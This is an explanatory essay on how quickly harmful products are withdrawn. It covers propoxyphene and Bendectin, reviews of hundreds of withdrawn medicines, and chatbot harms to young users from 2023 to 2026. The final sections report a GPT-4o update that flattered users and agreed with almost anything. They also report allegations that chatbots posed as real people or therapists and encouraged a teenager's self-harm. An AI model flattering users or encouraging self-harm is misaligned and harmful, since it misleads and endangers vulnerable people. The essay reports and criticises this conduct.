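Advisory committee members on both sides of the vote had wanted to know more about the drug's effects on the heart. A 2007 law had given the FDA the power to require safety studies of drugs already on sale, and the agency used it to order one from Xanodyne, which by then owned Darvon. The main study was to test doses above the recommended maximum. To find out how high the doses could safely go, Xanodyne first gave healthy volunteers either propoxyphene or a placebo for 11 days.

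The researchers monitored the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover with each beat. If this takes too long, the heart can fall into a dangerous rhythm. International guidelines associate an average increase of more than 20 milliseconds with a substantially greater risk. The FDA (2010) reported that the average increase reached 29.8 milliseconds at 600 milligrams a day, the highest dose on the label, and 38.2 milliseconds at 900 milligrams. The study stopped because of safety concerns before anyone took a higher dose.

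On 18 November 2010 the FDA telephoned the manufacturers and asked them to withdraw propoxyphene. It told the public the next day. Propoxyphene was the first drug to leave the market because of a study required under the 2007 law, according to The Pink Sheet's *Propoxyphene Marketing Halted By FDAAA-Required QT Safety Study*. The approvals formally ended in March 2014.

The result changed the FDA's mind because it showed a danger at the recommended dose, which was the test the agency had chosen. The withdrawal came 16 months after the order. Laboratory studies after the FDA's 1979 hearing had already found small changes of the same kind, so researchers could have tried the drug on volunteers decades earlier.

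The FDA seems to have been right to act against propoxyphene, but the heart evidence may have been a weaker reason than the overdose deaths, which the agency had known about since 1978. Among Tennessee Medicaid patients between 1992 and 2007, propoxyphene users had the same rate of sudden cardiac death as similar people who took no opioid (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.23), but their rate of death from drug poisoning was 85% higher (1.85, interval 1.07 to 3.19).

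### Deaths after the withdrawal

Hawton and colleagues projected the 1998 to 2004 trend in deaths in England and Wales forward to 2010 and compared it with the actual deaths once the withdrawal began. The poisoning figures cover people who had taken a single drug, with or without alcohol.

| Deaths per quarter, 2005 to 2010 | Expected without withdrawal | Estimated actual | Change | 95% confidence interval |
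|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-proxamol, including accidents | 40 | 15 | −25 | −38 to −12 |
| Seven other painkillers, including accidents | 55 | 63 | +8 | −7 to +24 |
| Suicides by any method | 1,129 | 1,140 | +11 | −81 to +104 |

A reduction of 25 deaths per quarter over 24 quarters comes to 600 fewer deaths. Doctors prescribed more of several other painkillers, but Hawton and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths from them. A rise is still possible, because their best estimate was eight extra deaths per quarter, which would cancel about a third of the reduction, and the upper limit of the interval would cancel nearly all of it. The total number of suicides did not fall, but it varies so much that a reduction of about 20 per quarter would not be noticeable.

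MHRA (2009), a letter from the British regulator to a member of the public, put the saving at about 300 lives a year, three times as many. Deaths from co-proxamol were already falling before 2005, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates how many deaths the withdrawal prevented.

Evidence from other countries also suggests that substitution was limited. In Ireland, which ended sales at once in January 2006, hospitals saw 84% fewer deliberate overdoses involving the drug over the next three years, according to *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital*. In one region of France, other opioids of similar strength replaced only about a quarter of the lost doses, according to *Use of analgesics in France, following dextropropoxyphene withdrawal*. Sweden got much of the benefit without a ban by restricting prescribing between 2000 and 2002, and deaths from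 the drug fell by 62%.

The American effect is harder to isolate. Among 31 million insured people, overdoses linked to prescription opioids were down 20% two years later, according to HealthDay's *Changing Opioid Rx Formulations May Help Curb Abuse* (2015). But a harder-to-abuse version of OxyContin had been introduced three months before propoxyphene was withdrawn, and the study could not separate the effects of the two changes.

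Some patients lost a drug that they felt worked for them. In its letter, the MHRA admitted that the decision had tested medicines regulation "to the extreme". As a compromise, British doctors could go on prescribing co-proxamol as an unlicensed drug, on their own responsibility. Other patients moved to stronger drugs. Prescriptions for morphine in England rose 35% above the earlier trend, though not necessarily because of the withdrawal.

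### Bendectin and the lawsuits

Bendectin combined doxylamine, an antihistamine, with pyridoxine (vitamin B6). The FDA approved it in 1956 for nausea in pregnancy. It originally had a third ingredient, which the maker dropped in 1976 because it added nothing. Up to 80% of pregnant women have nausea or vomiting, and Bendectin was the only drug FDA-approved to treat these symptoms, according to *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination*.

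By 1980 there were scattered reports of deformities in babies whose mothers had taken Bendectin, and critics complained that the reports were poorly documented. Such reports were bound to appear. If 3 in 100 babies have a serious defect whatever their mothers take, then among a million women who used the drug, about 30,000 would have an affected baby by coincidence. Many of them would remember taking the pills in the weeks when the baby's organs were forming.

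Hundreds of lawsuits followed, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *FDA Approves Return of Drug for Morning Sickness* (2013). On 9 June 1983 the maker, Merrell Dow, stopped selling Bendectin worldwide. It blamed bad publicity and the burden of litigation, and maintained that the evidence did not show the drug caused birth defects. The same day, the FDA announced that the company had acted independently of the agency.

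The FDA's later review is better evidence than the company's denial, because any company would deny that its drug had harmed babies. The agency could approve copies of Bendectin only if the original had not been withdrawn for reasons of safety or effectiveness, so two businesses interested in reviving the drug petitioned it for a ruling in 1992 and 1997. FDA's *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999) describes how officials checked published studies, reports of side effects from the United States and abroad, and the agency's own records. Seven years after the first petition, they concluded that the drug had not been withdrawn for either reason.

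Researchers have since gathered a lot of evidence that the combination is safe for the fetus, but not all studies agree. *Vitamin B6 in nausea and vomiting of pregnancy* reports that, in a large group of pregnancies in Quebec, women who took it in the first three months had more babies with major malformations, including spina bifida. One result does not outweigh the rest, especially since anyone who checks many kinds of defect will find some increases by chance. But it does mean that Bendectin is very probably safe rather than certainly safe.

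Lawsuits can lead a company to withdraw a safe drug because the company pays to defend the drug but receives only part of its value. For example, a hypothetical drug earns its maker $20 million a year, but each year of sales leads to 300 lawsuits that cost $100,000 each to defend. The company loses $10 million a year even if it wins every case, so it does better to stop selling the drug, however much the drug helps patients.

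Stopping sales prevents new claims but does not end existing ones. One Bendectin case, Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, reached the Supreme Court in 1993, ten years after the withdrawal. The court made federal judges responsible for checking that expert testimony rests on reliable methods, which may protect other drugs from weak claims.

### Thirty years without it

After Bendectin left the US market, more American women were hospitalised with the most severe form of pregnancy sickness. *Maternal safety* reports a twofold increase. *The Leading Concerns of American Women with Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy* reports a threefold increase between 1983 and 1988, and no such rise in Canada, where doctors kept prescribing the combination. The Canadian comparison makes it more likely that the withdrawal caused the increase, but hospital admission practices may also have changed differently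 in the two countries, and the difference between the two estimates is another reason for caution.

How much relief the women lost depends on how well the drug worked, and the evidence for that is thin. In the 1970s, researchers enrolled 2,308 women at 14 American clinics in a trial of Bendectin's ingredients, but nobody published the results until Zhang and Persaud (2017), in *8-Way Randomized Controlled Trial of Doxylamine, Pyridoxine and Dicyclomine*. The 2013 approval relied on a single trial, and *Doxylamine-pyridoxine for nausea and vomiting of pregnancy randomized placebo controlled trial* reports that successive accounts of that trial described its methods and outcomes differently.

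Women could also still buy both ingredients separately, doxylamine as a sleeping pill and pyridoxine as a vitamin. But doxylamine packets carried warnings that pregnant women should consult a professional first or not take it at all, and many women presumably followed them.

The FDA's 1999 finding allowed copies of the drug, but the agency did not approve the combination again until 8 April 2013, under the name Diclegis. Britain approved it in 2018, according to *Patterns of antiemetic medication use during pregnancy*. Although no authority had banned Bendectin, it took three decades to reverse its removal.

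### When a short delay is a bad sign

| | Propoxyphene, US | Propoxyphene, Britain | Bendectin, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 1978 or earlier | 1980 or earlier | 1980 or earlier |
| Recognition | About 1979 for overdose; 2010 for heart effects at normal doses | 1985 | None |
| First action | About 1979: stronger warnings | 1985: warning to doctors | No FDA request or order to stop sales |
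| Withdrawal | November 2010 | December 2007 | June 1983 |
| Signal-to-withdrawal delay | At least 32 years | At least 27 years | At least 3 years |
| Recognition-to-withdrawal delay | About 31 years for overdose; days for heart effects | About 22 years | Does not apply |

Britain's record looks less impressive when set out this way, because it ended ordinary sales only three years before the United States and had also relied on warnings for about two decades.

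A short delay is good only if the product is harmful, and the length of the delay doesn't show whether it was. Judged by delay alone, Bendectin would be the most successful of the three withdrawals. Lawsuits don't reliably lead to the right outcome either. Public Citizen's suit against the FDA forced officials to answer a petition about a dangerous drug, which they then refused. The suits against Merrell Dow led to Bendectin's withdrawal without requiring any official to decide whether it was dangerous.

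The two drugs also differed in what patients could take instead. Propoxyphene had substitutes that worked at least as well and killed fewer people. Regulators could reasonably have acted on incomplete evidence, because even a mistaken withdrawal would have done patients little harm. Bendectin was the only approved treatment for a condition that affects most pregnancies, so there was a reason to demand strong evidence before withdrawing it. Merrell Dow did not have to consider what patients would lose before it stopped selling the drug.

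## What reviews of hundreds of withdrawn medicines show

Propoxyphene and Bendectin were unusual cases, so they are a poor guide to how long a withdrawal normally takes. The best general evidence comes from a 2016 review of 462 withdrawn medicines by Onakpoya and two colleagues at Oxford. Over the decades, doctors became faster at reporting harms, but regulators and manufacturers did not become consistently faster at acting on the reports.

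### How the researchers dated each withdrawal

The researchers searched the World Health Organization's list of banned and restricted medicines, drug regulators' websites, textbooks on side effects and databases of medical papers. They found 644 medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn in at least one country. They excluded 182 of these, including 96 herbal or over-the-counter products and 75 medicines that companies had dropped for commercial reasons.

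For each medicine, the reviewers recorded the year of launch, the year the reaction was first reported in print, and the year of the first withdrawal anywhere. They also checked the references in the papers they found for earlier reports. If several reactions led to a withdrawal, they counted from the earliest report of any of them.

| Interval | All 462 medicines: median (interquartile range) | Launched after 1960: median (interquartile range) |
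|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years (2 to 20) | 4 years (1 to 10) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6 to 34) | 10 years (3 to 19) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years (1 to 15) | 3 years (0 to 8) |

The interquartile range covers the middle half of the medicines. The bottom row shows the delay from signal to withdrawal. About a quarter of the medicines left a market within a year or so of the first report, and another quarter took 15 years or more. The medians of eight and six years do not add up to 18 because a different medicine falls in the middle of each ranking.

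### Faster reports without faster action

The more recently a drug was launched, the sooner after launch someone published a report of harm. Onakpoya and colleagues attribute this largely to better monitoring, and add that more people may now take a new drug, which reveals its harms earlier. The time from launch to withdrawal also shortened, mainly because the first report came earlier. For drugs launched after 1960, the time from that report to withdrawal did not shorten consistently. Drugs with an early first report were not withdrawn any sooner after that report than other drugs.

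Detection had therefore improved, but the later stages, proving the cause and deciding what to do, had not clearly improved. The researchers suggest that it is hard to tell whether a drug caused a reaction, and that regulators act inconsistently on the reports they receive. Collecting more reports does not solve either problem.

The search ended in 2014, which makes the delays for newer drugs look shorter than they were. A drug launched in 2004 could appear in the review only if it was withdrawn from a market within ten years, while a drug launched in 1954 had sixty. This cut-off probably exaggerates the improvement in reporting, and it may explain part of the difference between six years and three in the bottom row. It also strengthens the main finding, because the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten even though the slowest recent cases were missing.

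From 1985 onwards, however, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with about half across the whole review. If 1985 refers to the year of launch, as on the review's graphs, the cut-off inflates this figure too. But the wording fits the year of withdrawal better, in which case action may have sped up more than the review's main conclusion implies.

### How often case reports were enough

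The review lists case reports as the best evidence available before withdrawal for 330 of the 462 medicines (71%). Only 33 withdrawals were supported by randomised trials or by systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. The review's grading scale puts case-control studies, such as the Yale study of phenylpropanolamine, in the same class as case reports, so the 330 may include some medicines whose best evidence was a case-control study, but probably not many. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), a study by the same researchers of 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths, attributed 79 withdrawals to case reports and only three to case-control studies.

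Regulators and manufacturers have often acted on the kind of evidence that the FDA considered insufficient for phenylpropanolamine. This doesn't show that case reports are reliable, because the review covers only withdrawn medicines. It leaves out case reports that never led to a withdrawal, and it does not test whether each withdrawal was correct. A few case reports are convincing on their own, such as one of a patient who died within minutes of an injection of technetium fanolesomab, a drug used in medical scans. Others can mislead, as the scattered reports about Bendectin did.

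Reliance on them has declined. They were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s, 68% of those from the 1980s and 35% of those from 2000 to 2008. The last figure is based on only 9 of 26 drugs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 54%, but even the upper end is below the figure for the 1980s. Better evidence takes time to collect, and the 2015 study suggests that waiting for it may be one reason faster reporting did not lead to faster withdrawal.

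### Deaths and worldwide withdrawals

The 2015 study measured the delay to withdrawal from the first reported death rather than from the first report of any reaction. Of 81 drugs launched after 1950, 31 (38%) left a market within a year of that report, 12 (15%) in the second year, and 38 (47%) after more than two years.

The delay averaged 13 years for drugs that caused deaths by overdose, compared with four years for drugs that killed people at normal doses. This may be partly because some agencies judge a drug at its recommended dose, as the FDA did with propoxyphene. The longest delay in the study was 56 years, for the sedative phenobarbital. A doctor reported a fatal poisoning in 1929, and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1985.

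The same researchers found a much shorter delay in *Worldwide withdrawal of medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), which covered 40 medicines withdrawn from every country where they had been sold. The median time from first report to withdrawal was one year, with an interquartile range of 0 to 5.8 years.

The medians of six years, three years and one year differ because they describe different groups of drugs. The six-year figure includes medicines from before modern drug regulation, some of which doctors had used for generations. The three-year figure covers only drugs launched after 1960. The one-year figure covers 40 drugs launched from 1950 onwards and withdrawn worldwide, which were probably the clearest cases. Twenty-seven of them had been linked to deaths. Manufacturers also started about two-thirds of these withdrawals, and a manufacturer can stop sales in every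 country at once. All but one of the 40 drugs were withdrawn worldwide within a year of the first national withdrawal.

Of the 462 medicines in the main review, only 43 (9%) left the market worldwide, while 179 (39%) left it in just one country. Some of the 179 may have been sold in few countries, but regulators also disagree about whether to withdraw a medicine. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

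The median delay in the main review covers only the time until the first country withdrew a medicine, so it understates the wait for patients elsewhere, such as Americans taking propoxyphene. The difference is greatest for poorer countries. African countries withdrew an average of 1.2 of the medicines each, compared with 6.2 in Europe, and the African countries that did withdraw them usually took longer.

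### How the method affects the figures

The most serious limit of these reviews is that they leave out products that were never withdrawn. Suppose ten drugs cause equally serious harm. Six leave the market 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 years after the first report of harm, and the other four are still on sale after 20 years. A review of withdrawn drugs would include only the first six and find a median delay of 3.5 years, but the median for all ten is 7 years.

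This is hard to correct for because nobody has a list of the drugs that should have been withdrawn. According to the 2015 study, some medicines, especially psychiatric ones, have stayed on sale despite reportedly causing deaths. Regulators may have been slow to act on some of these, while others, like acetaminophen, may do more good than harm.

Leaving out non-prescription drugs probably also makes the median understate the typical delay in the United States, where phenylpropanolamine and other monograph ingredients had long delays. The size of this bias is unknown because over-the-counter drugs tend to be milder and other countries regulated them differently.

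Recording only the year of each event matters less. A report in December and a withdrawal the following month count as a one-year delay, while a report in January and a withdrawal in December of the same year count as zero. These errors largely cancel out across hundreds of drugs and hardly affect a median of six years. But a recorded delay of one year could be anything from a few days to almost two years.

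The last problem is that the three reviews recorded when harm was first reported, but not when a regulator or manufacturer accepted that the drug probably caused it. They therefore cannot show the delay between recognition and withdrawal, and six years overestimates how long officials typically left a drug on sale after accepting the danger.

Unpublished reports, by contrast, can make the recorded delay shorter than the true one, because a company may know of a harm before anyone publishes it. Doctors published reports of only two of eight deaths linked to dithiazanine iodide, a treatment for intestinal worms. The other six appeared in a drug company's brochure.

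### Studies since 2020

Recent studies suggest that regulators usually respond to a new harm by changing the label, and that safety withdrawals are uncommon. The evidence that regulators have become faster is weak, and none of these studies repeats the earlier measurement of the time from the first report of harm to withdrawal.

The FDA publishes quarterly lists of possible new risks, called safety signals, found in its database of side-effect reports. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed up 603 of these signals from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021 the FDA had settled 413 of them, including 93% of those that were at least three years old. It took action on 78% of the settled signals, nearly always by changing a label.

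Published research was often little help in checking those decisions. At least one study supported the FDA's action for only 17 of the 57 settled signals with relevant publications. The agency may have had better evidence that it did not publish, or it may have acted mainly on the reports. Some signals stay open for months. A possible interaction between sirolimus, which transplant patients take, and other drugs was on the FDA's *April - June 2022* list, and the agency was still considering whether to act in February 2023.

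*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether the FDA has become faster. It covers 560 new drugs approved between 2001 and 2019, before and after the 2007 law that let the agency order the propoxyphene heart study. For each drug, the researchers looked for the first safety withdrawal, new boxed warning or safety communication. Because they also included drugs on which the FDA never acted, their main comparison avoids the worst bias in the reviews of withdrawals.

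Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 34 of the 164 older drugs (21%) and 57 of the 396 newer ones (14%). After adjusting for differences between the drugs, Doernberg and colleagues estimated that the time to first action was 0.40 times as long under the new law. The 95% confidence interval was 0.15 to 1.07, so the data are compatible with a very large reduction or with none.

Among the drugs that did face action within five years, the median time from approval to action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, a statistically significant drop. Because that time includes the period before the first report of harm, earlier detection could have shortened it without any faster decisions, as seems to have happened with the older drugs in the Oxford review.

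*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* examined medicines that the EU approved centrally between 2011 and 2023. Companies gave commercial reasons for 41 of the 42 withdrawals. The exception was Picato, a gel for a skin condition, which the EU approved in 2012. It left the market in 2020 because users had a higher rate of skin cancer. Its trials could hardly have revealed this risk, since nobody in them used the gel for more than three days.

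Safety withdrawals may be less rare than this suggests. European regulators withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone because it damaged the liver, but its manufacturer said it had stopped sales for commercial reasons. Slow harms from many of the newer medicines have also had little time to appear. Older medicines can still be withdrawn too. The Spanish drug agency issues alerts about both old and new medicines, and *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* (Montané and Santesmases, 2023) found that 8 of 92 alerts between 2013 and 2019 led to a withdrawal.

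Lane (2022), in *How can evidence-based medicine (EBM) methodology support drug withdrawals?*, estimated that nine European withdrawals and suspensions between 2012 and 2016 together prevented about 3,020 adverse reactions a year in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The reactions ranged from weight loss to cancer. The estimate does not subtract any harm caused by the drugs that patients took instead.

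Countries still reach different decisions about the same drug. In *US postmarketed drug removals*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) counted 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026, for commercial as well as safety reasons. Of these, 25 were still on sale in at least one EU country, including 15 that they class as FDA withdrawals.

Four drugs later returned to the American market, including two treatments for irritable bowel syndrome. The maker of alosetron stopped selling it in 2000 because it had caused serious bowel injuries, and it came back two years later for women only. Tegaserod was withdrawn in 2007 over heart attacks and strokes and returned 12 years later, also for women only.

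## Chatbots and harm to young users, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, companies and governments have mostly dealt with harmful chatbots by protecting one group of users, as with alosetron. They have restricted or changed what children can use, while adults keep the service. Replika and Character.AI are companion chatbots, which people use for an ongoing personal relationship. Replika gives each user a single virtual friend, and Character.AI offers many invented characters. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a general assistant, though many people confide in it too.

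The worst harms linked to these products are self-harm and suicide. Most of the public evidence comes from lawsuits, in which families make allegations and companies deny them. Companies have admitted some faults in their products, and judges have ruled on points of law. But no court, regulator or company appears to have accepted that a chatbot probably caused a young person's death, so this harm does not yet count as recognised under the definition applied to medicines.

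### Italy's order against Replika

The San Francisco company Luka launched the chatbot Replika in 2017, according to Reuters' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data* (2023). On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy, which Replika could not work without. The order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), cites recent press reports of tests in which the app gave children wholly unsuitable replies. The Garante found that sign-up asked only for a name, an email address and a gender, and that the chatbot carried on even after users said they were underage.

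The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an urgency rule that gave the full board up to 30 days to confirm it. The order took effect as soon as Luka received it, and by 3 March the company had reported blocking access from Italy. The process took weeks, about as long as the recovery of Elixir Sulfanilamide.

The Garante could act so quickly because it needed only grounds to believe that Luka was breaking data protection law, not proof that Replika had injured anyone. That law requires a company to be able to show that it complies. Luka was therefore in roughly the position of a drug company before approval, even though its product had been on the market for more than five years.

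Making the product safe for children took much longer. In June 2023 the Garante suspended its order on condition that Luka put an age check on every registration page, stop a rejected child from immediately trying again with another date of birth, and plan better ways of keeping under-18s out. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) found that the checks were still easy to evade. Users could change their date of birth after registering, and get round the 24-hour wait after a rejection by using a private browser window and a different email address.

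According to its press statement, *AI* (2025), the Garante fined Luka €5 million, and an appeal was pending. The decision mentions foreign reports of self-harm associated with Replika, but the breaches it established concern privacy notices and missing age checks. The Garante had accepted that Replika posed a risk to children, but not that it had harmed them.

### Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI soon after he turned 14 in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. According to Claims Journal (2025), she alleged that the chatbots presented themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, and that Google had helped create the technology. The filing of the lawsuit is the best date for the first signal, although earlier complaints may exist.

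The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Judge Anne Conway refused on 21 May 2025. She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", the news site Cheddar reported, although she let the company argue that its users had a right to receive it. She also allowed claims under product liability law, which makes companies pay for injuries from defective goods. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it.

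This ruling was important for later plaintiffs, but it did not address whether the chatbot caused the harm, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the allegations are true and considers whether they would justify a claim. A trial might have tested the allegations, but the parties filed notice of a settlement on 7 January 2026. The settlement included the company's two founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

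By then Character.AI had changed its service. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November and would be limited to two hours a day until then (Fortune, 2025). They could still use the characters to make videos and stories. The company also promised a new system for checking ages.

Futurism noticed that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits, but referred to news reports and to regulators' questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company admitted doubt about the product's basic design, which is more than admitting that a filter sometimes failed, but it did not accept that the product had hurt anyone.

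For under-18s, this was a withdrawal by the maker, 13 months after the first signal. No authority had ordered it, though pressure was growing. In September, the FTC (2025) had ordered Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and four other companies to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to children. It used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the companies had to answer questions but did not have to change anything. On 28 October, the day before Character.AI's announcement, two senators introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

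### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT in September 2024 to help with his studies, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that they also alleged OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

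On the same day, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it wanted to improve. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safety training could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, though it was describing the product in general and not Adam Raine's case. The weakness is serious because people who depend on a chatbot are likely to have long conversations with it.

In November OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had not caused the death. It argued mainly that Raine had reported suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

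Neither point settles the case. A person who was already ill can still be made worse, as many patients injured by medicines have been. The referrals show that one safeguard worked as OpenAI intended, but also that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger. A large part of the parents' dispute is whether it should then have continued the conversation.

California's courts are handling many of the suits against OpenAI together. The order on this arrangement, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raine case among others, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33 on 1 December. The newest case the article describes concerns a 15-year-old boy, though others concern adults. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how fast the harm is growing, because publicity brings in new plaintiffs whether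 or not a product is dangerous, as it did with Bendectin.

### The GPT-4o reversal

OpenAI had withdrawn a model update much faster four months before the Raines sued. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard AI model in ChatGPT, that flattered people and agreed with almost anything they wrote. Users posted examples over the weekend. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

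OpenAI explained on 2 May how it had come to release the update. Its engineers had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreement. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway. It later accepted that such a model could fuel anger, encourage impulsive acts and reinforce negative emotions, and that this raised concerns about mental health. It did not report any injuries.

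Reversing the update was far easier than withdrawing a drug. OpenAI still had the earlier version and could move every user back to it from its own servers, with no stock to recall from shops. It lost almost nothing by doing so, because customers kept a product they had liked the week before. The fault was also obvious to ordinary users within hours, unlike a small increase in the risk of stroke caused by a drug.

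The reversal did not remove the model at issue in the Raine case. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, so he had used earlier versions of GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but many users were attached to the old model and protested. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, less than six months after the Raine suit. The company's stated reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Drug companies also often give commercial reasons for withdrawals, as the maker of nefazodone did, so the explanation doesn't show whether the lawsuits played a part. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so the loss still affected several hundred thousand people.

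### What is known about cause

A case report about a drug often contains little more than a dose, a date and an injury. Chatbot cases can offer much more evidence, because the company or the user's family may hold a complete transcript. The transcript can prove that a chatbot gave a vulnerable person dangerous replies, but not what that person would have done without them, especially since people in despair may be the most likely to confide in a chatbot.

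Some cases would also occur by coincidence, as with birth defects among the children of Bendectin users. If 20 million teenagers use chatbots, and 10 in 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, about 2,000 users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots raised the risk by 5%, there would be 100 more deaths, which could still be hard to detect amid the normal yearly variation in national figures. A few dozen lawsuits are consistent with either no effect or a 5% increase.

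Chatbot use is common enough that even a small effect would matter. In a Common Sense Media survey cited by PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026), 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions, and a third used chatbots for social interaction or emotional support. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate covers all ages and depends on OpenAI's own method of detecting such conversations. It also measures how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, which may help some of them.

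Research on the products themselves has found uneven safeguards. McBain and colleagues (2025), at the research institute RAND, asked three leading chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had graded the questions by how dangerous a direct answer could be. The chatbots handled questions of very low and very high risk fairly well but were inconsistent on those of intermediate risk. The study tested only single answers, so it could not detect the deterioration in long conversations that OpenAI had admitted.

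Evidence about users is weaker and mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot for four weeks. At the end, the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbots. But participants chose how much to use them, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who already used Replika, and 3% credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The survey relied on the students' own accounts and had no comparison group, so this finding is about as reliable as a set of favourable case reports.

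None of these studies compares suicide attempts among similar young people who did and did not use chatbots. A case-control study could, and it would not have too few users, as the Yale study of phenylpropanolamine did. In an invented example, 240 of 300 teenagers who had attempted suicide had used a companion chatbot, compared with 216 of 300 who had not attempted suicide. The odds ratio is (240/60) ÷ (216/84), or about 1.56, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.06 to 2.27, so 600 participants would be enough to show a statistically significant association.

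They would not be enough to establish the cause. Loneliness and depression are harder to measure than smoking or blood pressure, change from week to week, and may lead people both to chatbots and to suicide. Investigators would need to know how each teenager felt before starting to use a chatbot. The companies' conversation records would help, if researchers could get them with proper consent.

### Lawsuits by states

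State governments have started to sue without waiting for such a study. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Part of its case is that the gunman in a deadly attack at Florida State University had sought advice from ChatGPT beforehand. Perry (2026) reported in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, arguing that OpenAI had admitted it could not regulate its own technology.

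Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes the two parts of Florida's request. The state wants OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors, which would be a withdrawal for one group, like Character.AI's. It also wants the company barred from developing AI models without guardrails from a third party. This bar would not affect models already in use. It resembles premarket approval, except that a judge would impose it on a single company. By early December, no court appeared to have granted either part.

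On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated their complaints, which share long identical passages, but filed them separately. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the attorneys general want local juries to hear the cases. They are asking for fines, the deletion of data, and injunctions that could halt testing of advanced AI until OpenAI meets certain conditions.

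The states rely mainly on consumer protection law. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, hid features that encouraged dependence, and failed to check users' ages properly. A state may therefore be able to win by proving that the advertising was misleading, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The government did something similar in 1937 when it seized Elixir Sulfanilamide because the name was false. Both approaches have a similar drawback, because a company might satisfy the law by changing its claims without changing its product.

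OpenAI replied that its protections for young users were ahead of many competitors' and that no system could be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that in August 2026 the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. These are real changes, but they came nearly a year after the Raine lawsuit, and nobody outside the company has yet shown how well they work.

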